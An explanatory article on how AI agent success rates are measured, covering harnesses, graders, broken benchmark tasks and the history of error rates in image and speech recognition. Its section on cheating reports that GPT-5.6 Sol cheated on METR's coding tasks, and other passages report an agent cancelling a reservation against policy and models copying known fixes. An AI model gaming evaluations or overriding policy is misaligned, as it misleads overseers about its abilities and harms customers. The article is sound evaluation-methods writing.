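# AI success rates on agent tasks: how they have changed and how to read them

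## What does a success rate on agent tasks measure?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as reading a file, running a program or clicking through a website, then uses the result to choose the next one. Developers and researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The main result is usually a success rate, the share of task attempts that count as complete. The error rate is 100 per cent minus that share. Companies quote these rates when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products.

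### One task, from instruction to verdict

In an invented office task, an agent is given a folder on a test computer that holds 38 expense claims from March, a spreadsheet ledger and two versions of the company's travel policy. The newer version has a lower limit for hotels. The agent is told to enter the March claims in the ledger, mark every claim that the policy does not allow, and save a one-page summary for the finance director.

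The model only takes in text or images and produces text, so it cannot open a folder by itself. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the instruction and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to list the files. The harness carries out the request, adds the listing to the conversation and calls the model again. After perhaps thirty such rounds, the model writes that the work is complete, and the harness ends the attempt.

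*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, formally defines an agent as a pair (m, h) of a model m and a harness h. The harness is a set of three procedures, which select what the model sees, execute its output and determine when to stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise writes in its practical guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

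A grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be a test, a rubric, a person or a model. In this example, a short program could check that the ledger has 38 new rows, the totals agree, the three forbidden claims are marked and the summary exists. If the agent used the old hotel limit and marked only two of the three claims, all-or-nothing scoring would count the attempt as a failure, although most of the work is right. The agent's closing message that everything is in order doesn't affect the grade. Anthropic also separates the record of an attempt from its outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

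Models vary from run to run, so the same agent might well pick the newer policy tomorrow. Each task therefore has its own chance of success, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. The average of these chances over all N tasks in a benchmark is pass@1, the average chance of success on a single attempt:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

If an agent attempts each of 200 office tasks once and passes 130, its success rate is 65% and its error rate is 35%. The success rate is an estimate of pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. For k attempts at the same task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

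Reports often give a human baseline next to an agent's success rate, which is the rate that people reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. The meaning of the baseline depends on those conditions. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, and said that humans can solve 100% of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game, and it doesn't measure how well an ordinary player does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) later estimated from the logs of the public games that the average human tester scored 48% under the benchmark's own scoring.

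### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 also provides the clearest recent case of one model getting two very different results. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize published its test results for the model the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, on the same hidden set of games.

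Neither number is a success rate in the strict sense. For each completed level the score is

(human actions ÷ agent actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. An agent that needs 20 actions against a human 10 earns 25% for the level, and a level it never completes earns nothing. Later levels weigh more than early ones, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human figure. So 62.7% does not mean that Astra finished 62.7% of the games. The lesson about harnesses holds all the same.

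The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long conversation instead of letting the old parts drop out. OpenAI had explained in July why this matters, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to make sense of the game afresh each turn. It also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games went from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the foundation's own runs with Astra point the same way:

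| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The well-known comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% mixes two effort levels, since the first figure was measured at maximum effort and the second at high effort. The figures are 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high effort.

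Reasoning effort, the setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers, is one kind of budget. Raising it from low to maximum more than tripled the score with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter harness. Oddly, the run without reasoning scored twice as high as the run at low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so we can't tell how much of that difference is due to chance. A larger reasoning budget also does not always cost more money, since the run at maximum effort was the cheapest with both harnesses.

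Budgets can also limit the number of actions or rounds. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. With a limit of twenty rounds, an attempt at the expense task that needed thirty would have failed regardless of the model's ability.

People who leave out the harness end up comparing scores that aren't comparable. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after the launch was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The technology news site admits that it published this comparison too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still an enormous jump.

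Before Astra appeared, François Chollet, co-founder of the foundation, said which test setups he accepts, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can switch on, provided that the settings and the cost are clear. By those criteria both scores are fair, including the 99.9%. The Standard figure suits comparisons between companies' models, and the Provider Adapter figure better reflects what customers get when they use the vendor's own features.

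### How much the harness usually matters

A gap of 37 points is not typical. It is probably so large because the test is a long game with no instructions, in which an agent that forgets does badly, and the two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. On other tests the effects are often smaller, though still large enough to change a ranking, and a few are just as large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, at 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. It also cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on SWE-bench Verified Mini, another software-repair benchmark. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models through seven harnesses on 274 tasks of mostly office-like work. No harness was best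 for all ten models, and for GLM-5.3 the share of tasks with full credit differed by 13.5 points between the best and the worst harness. Mean scores, which include partial credit, varied across harnesses by 5 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

Most such comparisons run each combination only once, which is a weakness because results can vary between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing control by rerunning the same agent with nothing changed. They tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to open-source software. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed the pass-or-fail result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same agent. On the remaining tasks, which four of the models attempted, eight of twelve differences between two harnesses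 were at most 5 points. But one harness, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. A harness effect of ten points is therefore possible on coding tasks, but a gap of three points between two single runs is little evidence that the harnesses differ.

Less visible test conditions, such as internet access, can affect a success rate more than the choice of product. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could reach the internet, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, in 71% of their attempts. They discarded those runs and cut the connection, because a success rate that counted those attempts accurately would still have been almost useless for measuring repair skill.

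### Who chooses the tasks

The same study shows that an agent's success rate depends on which tasks a benchmark includes, even when the model and harness stay the same. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, passed 22% to 33% of the 45 hardest tasks, depending on harness and run, and 67% to 72% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 80% to 84% of the hardest tasks and 93% to 95% of the others.

Authors make choices of this kind for good reasons. Anthropic advises that a test of capability should start with a low pass rate and focus on tasks the agent struggles with, because a test that agents already pass leaves no room for improvement. It also advises that a test meant to catch declines in performance should have a pass rate near 100%. Yao and colleagues took work objectives from user logs and public workflows, then made them more demanding, so that an agent has to pick the right version of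 a document or avoid entering a record twice. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135, looking for games that people can solve, that random play almost never solves, and that need no language or outside knowledge.

Benchmarks also tend to favour work that can be checked automatically in a sealed environment. They seldom include other parts of an expenses clerk's job, such as calling the colleague who lost a receipt or arguing with the manager who wants an exception. An agent that scores 65% on a benchmark of office tasks has completed 65% of those tasks, which does not show that it can do 65% of office work or of the clerk's job. The true share could be higher or lower, because the benchmark may leave out both the dealings with other people and hundreds of routine entries that the agent would get right. ARC Prize acknowledges that its own benchmark,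 ARC-AGI-3, does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Accuracy and error

Even with the model, harness, budget and tasks all fixed, the same improvement can look small or large depending on whether one counts successes or failures. Suppose the agent's success rate on the office tasks rises from 90% to 99%. Out of 1,000 attempts, it now completes 990 instead of 900, a 10% increase in finished work. Its failures fall from 100 to 10, a 90% decrease. Someone who counts finished ledgers will notice a modest gain, while the colleague who repairs the faulty ones will have most of that work taken away.

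A rise from 50% to 59% also adds nine points but removes only 18% of the failures. This difference is hard to see in percentage points, especially near the top of the scale, where another tenfold cut in failures, from 1% to 0.1%, raises the success rate by less than one point.

Log-odds are a way to put such changes on one scale. Divide the success rate p by the error rate 1 − p to get the odds, then take the logarithm:

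log-odds = log₁₀ ( p / (1 − p) )

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Odds of success | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 to 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 999 to 1 | 3.00 |

Going from 50% to 90%, then to 99% and 99.9%, raises the log-odds by about 1 each time, although the gains in percentage points shrink from 40 to 9 to 0.9. Rates below 50% have negative log-odds, so 10% has log-odds of −0.95, the negative of the value for 90%. Many authors use the natural logarithm instead of base 10, which multiplies every value by about 2.3. A rate of 100% has no finite log-odds because there are no failures to divide by.

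If an agent has a true success rate of 99% on every task and its attempts are independent, it will complete a 200-task benchmark without a failure about one time in seven. An agent at 99.9% will do so about four times in five. One flawless run on a benchmark of that size is therefore not enough to tell the two agents apart, even though one fails ten times as often as the other.

The scale also works only with counts of successes and failures, so it does not apply to Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. That figure is an average of efficiency scores, in which a quick level can make up for a slow one in the same game. It therefore does not show that the agent fails once in a thousand attempts.

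## How is it decided that a task was done?

A short program graded the expense task in the last section by counting rows and comparing totals. Such a program catches only the mistakes its author thought of. If the agent had also deleted the February claims, the attempt would still have passed, because none of the checks cover February. Other grading methods may miss different mistakes or reject good work, and switching methods can change a success rate by tens of percentage points.

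### Checks of the final state

When a task is to change something, such as a booking or a file, a benchmark can store the correct end state and compare the agent's result with it. tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, does this with the company's database. The check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time.

Checking the end state can pass an agent that did nothing if the correct end state is the same as the starting state. Some airline customers in tau-bench ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning only empty responses passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set. It therefore scored higher than an agent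 built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

A correct end state also doesn't show how the agent got there. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of the airline tasks in tau2-bench, a newer version of the benchmark. In that study, 8 to 17% of the agents' changes to the records broke company policy even though the final database was correct.

The opposite mistake happens when a task has more right outcomes than its author wrote down. An agent told to find a certain phone in the classified ads may pick a different but equally valid listing, and the check fails it. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts review 1,302 runs of web agents on five benchmarks and compared their verdicts with the benchmarks' rule-based checks. The checks passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts judged successful, though 83.8% of the runs they passed were real successes.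 The checks therefore counted about 67 successes for every 100 the experts found, so the official scores were about a third too low.

Checks can also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, no longer worked because the websites had changed since its release. This lowered one agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

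### Unit tests

Software benchmarks usually run tests on the agent's code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the process for the 500 repairs in that benchmark. Each task comes from a problem that a project's developers have already fixed. The agent gets the problem report and the old code, but doesn't see the tests. When it finishes, the grader runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes both before and after a correct fix, and is there to check that the agent hasn't damaged the rest of the program. The agent's code has to pass every test in both sets.

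Developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, so they can reject other fixes that work. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem report never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls its function something else fails immediately. OpenAI calls such tests too narrow. Other tests are too wide. One task comes from a change that repaired three faults, and the tests cover all three, but the agent's instructions describe only one. Models often made the requested repair and failed the tests for the other two.

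Tests can also be too lenient. KernelBench measures how well AI models write fast programs for graphics chips. It tests the programs on random numbers, but always with the same data shapes and memory layout. According to Zhu and colleagues, this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

### Checkpoints and rubrics

State checks and unit tests usually score a task as either passed or failed. Some benchmarks instead give partial credit for each intermediate goal, or checkpoint, that the agent reaches. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this for phone tasks. AndroidLab compares the elements on the screen with a list of sub-goals. In A3, a language model breaks the instruction down into necessary states, then checks the screenshots for each one.

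Checkpoints are useful for finding where an agent goes wrong, but less useful for judging whether the user got a useful result. An agent may get most of the credit for opening the right app and finding the right record, even if it then saves the wrong change. An agent that finds a legitimate shortcut may lose credit for the steps it skipped.

A rubric is a list of criteria for the finished work, each of which is either met or not. It suits reports and other work with no single correct answer. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, uses an AI model to judge 90 of its 100 tasks, because exact text checks are often too strict for free-form answers.

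There are two common ways to turn a rubric into a score, and they can give wildly different numbers. Suppose the finance director writes 20 criteria for the March expense claims, and the agent meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. On average it meets 18 of the 20, for a rubric score of 90%. The chance that it meets all 20 in the same attempt is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%.

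| Chance of meeting each criterion (= average score) | All 5 of 5 criteria met | All 20 of 20 criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

To meet all 20 criteria in half of its attempts, the agent would have to meet each one about 96.6% of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent. An agent that opens the old travel policy will probably miss several criteria together, so the failures fall in fewer attempts. In the extreme case, it meets all 20 criteria in nine attempts out of ten and none in the tenth, and its rubric average and rate of complete success are both 90%. If it instead misses exactly two criteria in every attempt, the average is still 90%, but no attempt is complete. A rubric average of 90% is therefore compatible with any rate of complete success from 0 to 90%, and readers need both numbers.

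Which score matters more depends on the work. A ledger that scores 18 out of 20 has most of the value of a perfect one if the director can fix the two wrong entries in a minute, but it may be worth nothing if it goes straight to the tax office. An unweighted average also counts a wrong total the same as a summary that runs over one page.

### People as graders

Perhaps the most natural test is whether the person who needs the work would accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) applied this test to code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, hired four active maintainers, the people who decide which proposed changes become part of a project, from three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

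The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers also estimated how close the fixes were to an acceptable change. The human fixes averaged about 90% on this measure, well above their 68% acceptance rate, because many of the rejected fixes were close to acceptable.

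After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the automated test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. Objections to style can't explain the whole gap, because the scores were still roughly half of the test scores when METR counted any patch that was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

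METR does not take this as proof that the agents could not do better. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may well be different in size for current models. The reason for a gap remains, since the tests check whether the code works in certain cases, while a maintainer has to maintain it afterwards.

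People can also compare two pieces of work and choose the better one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method for OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and a human professional, which took over an hour per comparison. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

GDPval's graders choose between a model's work and a human's, so their preferences don't show how often the model's work is acceptable. A poor report can beat a worse one, and an acceptable report can lose to a better one. The headline figure also counts ties, so the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, is the share of its deliverables that graders rated at least as good as the human's. Presentation also affects the grades. Claude did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.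 Telling GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, including their layout, raised its win rate by five points. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok, another of the models, occasionally referred to itself by name.

The advantage of judging by preference is that the test stays useful as models improve. When models regularly beat the human work, evaluators can replace it with a stronger model's output and keep comparing.

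### AI judges

Experts who need an hour per comparison are too slow and expensive for most benchmarks, so developers increasingly use an AI judge, a model that reads the record of an attempt or the finished work and gives a verdict. The judge's accuracy depends on what it has to decide. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with written rubrics, compared its judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on single criteria. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, made the same comparison for whole tasks.

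| Study | What the judge decides | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillForgeBench | one criterion | 96% | not given |
| ShellBench | one criterion | 89.9% | not given |
| iOSWorld | one whole phone task | 89% | not given |
| Wang and colleagues | one whole phone task | 76% to 91%, depending on judge | 88.4% |
| GDPval | which of two deliverables is better | 66% | 71% |

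The best AI judges therefore agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, which is good enough for many purposes. Wang and colleagues found that the most accurate judge produced success rates that closely tracked those based on human judgments. But they warn that a judge that gets 10 to 15% of attempts wrong can substantially change the ranking of agents.

A judge can agree closely with people on single criteria and still often misgrade whole tasks. In the *ShellBench* sample, the judge wrongly failed 16 of the 202 criteria that people found were met. If it made this mistake independently and at the same rate on every criterion, it would mark all the criteria as met in only about one in five flawless attempts at a 20-criterion task. *ShellBench* cautions that its check does not establish the accuracy of whole-task grades. Judges can do much better than this estimate.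 In one *SkillForgeBench* test with strict scoring, the human grade was 28% and two runs of the judge gave 28% and 30%.

Whether errors mostly pass failed runs or reject successful ones also matters more for a success rate than how many errors there are. In the web-agent study by Lù and colleagues, a GPT-4o judge caught 83.1% of the real successes, far more than the benchmarks' rules did, but only 69.8% of the runs it passed were real successes. For every 100 real successes, it therefore counted about 119, while the rules counted 67. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) later tested a better-designed judge on the same runs. The judge's success rates differed from the human ones by 5.9 points on average, compared with 9.8 points for the rules. Wang and colleagues found that the kind of error also depends on the underlying model, with one model tending to reject good attempts and another to accept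 bad ones.

Having an AI judge grade the same conversation again doesn't help much with this kind of error. Im ran 2,160 customer-service conversations in tau2-bench and had an AI judge grade each one twice. The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of them, but agreed with the check of the final database in only 56.2%. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed the attempt, but the database check failed it.

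Human reviewers confirmed eleven such forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations, and the judge passed ten or eleven of them, depending on the set-up. A stronger model used as the judge still passed six. When it was also given the policy document, it caught all eleven but rejected most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly. A simple program without any AI caught all eleven by checking whether the database had changed when it shouldn't have, or the reverse. Eleven cases are few, and the comparison is unfair because the program uses the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was due. A company with real customers has no such key, which is why it would use a judge.

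### How many tasks are broken

Wrong answer keys are an old problem. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound, in which each item has a label. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five people reviewed each flagged item that was checked. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and about 6% were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, the best-known image collection. Correcting the labels did not change the models' ranking on the two sets studied more closely, but in simulations with a somewhat larger share of wrong labels, a smaller model overtook a bigger one.

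More can go wrong with agent benchmarks, since each task needs a working environment as well as a way to grade messy results. Zhu and colleagues turned the known problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It separates task validity (an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill in question) from outcome validity (a pass indicates success). When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, they found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in how results were reported in all ten. In one of them, SWE-Lancer, the tests were so poorly protected that an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks.

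OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the top score had reached 80.9%. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the 138 problems and too wide in 18.8%, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Models can pass most of the other 362, so overly strict tests are probably less common there, but lenient ones may not be. METR got a much lower figure when it had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. Both results can be right, because METR looked at failures from several models, some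 of them weak, and most of those failures came from wrong code. OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, and as models improve, bad tests cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

The audit also found some suspicious passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible, and every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, evidently because it had been trained on them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own systems.

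In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, after an audit of its 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were classed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so an outside estimate is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from a separate audit of the whole set that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

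If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound tasks could score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed some broken ones. The lower count of broken tasks leaves 531 sound ones, which means the model passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105.

This is possible because models can pass some broken tasks. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The AI-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, about 30 tasks, and the engineers most often chose this label for 9.4%, about 69 tasks. Although a task can have more than one fault, neither number is large enough to explain all the extra passes, so models must also pass some tasks with overly strict tests or vague instructions. They can guess what the developers did from the style of the surrounding code, or they may have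 seen the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Pro could therefore be worse at writing complete fixes of its own than one that scores 70%.

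Grading errors do the most damage to high scores. Let p be the true success rate, a the share of good attempts that the grader rejects and b the share of bad attempts that it accepts. The measured rate is then

measured rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a grader passes 5% of failed attempts and fails 5% of successful ones, an agent that succeeds half the time still scores 50%, because the errors cancel out. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that succeeds 99% of the time scores 94.1%. The 99% agent fails a tenth as often as the 90% agent, but its measured failure rate of 5.9% is more than a third of the other's 14%. To tell such agents apart, a benchmark needs a grader with a lower error rate than theirs.

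### When the agent cheats

Even a perfect grader needs a rule for attempts that reach the required result by forbidden means. METR (2026) ran into this in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the release. METR measures a time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the test at over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The rule for these attempts settled the result:

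| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Transformer notes that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol's result is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

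Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if you want the work done properly, but it may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill it hasn't shown. Leaving the attempts out works only if cheating is unrelated to how hard the task is. Here it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

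All three rules also depend on finding the cheating, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often cheating happens. It considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. METR based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

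## How far have error rates fallen?

The clearest way to see whether errors are falling is to give successive systems the same test under the same rules. Before agents, researchers did this for years with programs that recognise objects in photographs and programs that transcribe telephone calls. Errors fell by a factor of about twelve on photographs and about ten on telephone speech. Both kinds of program eventually beat a human baseline, though the baselines meant less than they seemed to. Agent benchmarks have much shorter histories because several became too easy for agents within two or three years.

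### Photographs, 2010 to 2017

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including breeds of dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, explains the rules. Teams trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled images and then ran them on 100,000 test images. A program could make five guesses per image, and the top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five matched the label.

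| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The organisers changed the categories in 2011 and 2012, then kept them the same. Over the next five years, the error rate fell from 16.4% to 2.25%, halving about every 21 months. The big drop in 2012 came from the first winning entry to use a large neural network, and by 2014 nearly every team used one. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), and the 2017 figure from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017).

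Allowing five guesses makes the test more forgiving. The organisers allowed them because many photographs show several objects but carry only one label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that a program then gets credit even if its first guess names a different object in the picture. This makes the error rate much lower. When the 2017 winners tested a single model on a separate set of images, its first guess was wrong 18.68% of the time, but its top-5 error was 4.47%. Their winning entry did better, partly because it combined several models.

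The human error rate on ImageNet is usually given as 5.1%, a figure that comes from one person. The organisers built a web page that showed a test image next to all 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures for each. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute and got 5.1% of them wrong. GoogLeNet, the best program in 2014, got 6.8% of the same 1,500 wrong. Another annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's error rate on those images.

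People and programs also failed for different reasons. Over a third of the better annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals, such as two of the more than 120 dog breeds, and about a quarter came from not knowing that a category existed. GoogLeNet was good at dog breeds, but about a fifth of its errors were on small or thin objects, which the annotator never missed.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. The paper warned that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning entry's error was less than half the human figure by 2017, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

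Some of the last errors were probably caused by wrong labels in the test. The organisers found wrong labels on about 0.3% of the images they checked. Northcutt and colleagues later estimated that about 6% of the validation set was mislabelled. A program can still have an error rate below 6% because its five guesses can include both the correct name and the wrong label.

### Telephone speech, 1995 to 2022

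Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations between strangers about a set topic. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference transcript

This measure counts errors per word, so it can't be compared directly with a success rate on whole tasks. As with the 20 rubric criteria in the last section, an error rate of 5% per word could still leave a mistake in most 20-word sentences.

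*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) collects the early milestones. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996 the word error rate was above 45% on Switchboard, which consists of telephone conversations, but below 5% for the same technology on speech read aloud.

| Date | Word error rate | Human figure cited at the time |
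|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | – |
| 2000 | 19.3% | – |
| 2004 | 15.2% | – |
| May 2015 (IBM) | 8.0% | about 4% |
| September 2016 (Microsoft) | 6.2% | – |
| October 2016 (Microsoft) | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| March 2017 (IBM) | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| August 2017 (Microsoft) | 5.1% | – |
| by 2022 (IBM) | 4.3% | – |
| the same IBM system, corrected test | 2.3% | 4.3% to 4.8% |

The figures up to 2004 come from different evaluations, so they are only a rough guide. From 2015 on, the systems transcribed the same test recordings, which date from 2000. The error rate fell much less steadily than on ImageNet. It more than halved between 1995 and 2000, then took over a decade to halve again.

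The estimated human error rate in speech recognition changed almost as much as the machine's in the last few years. Researchers had long cited 4%, but Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no clear source. They remeasured it by adding the test recordings to the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm without telling anyone. The transcribers had a word error rate of 5.9%. Microsoft's system had 5.8%, down from the 6.2% in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* a month earlier, and the company announced that it had reached human parity.

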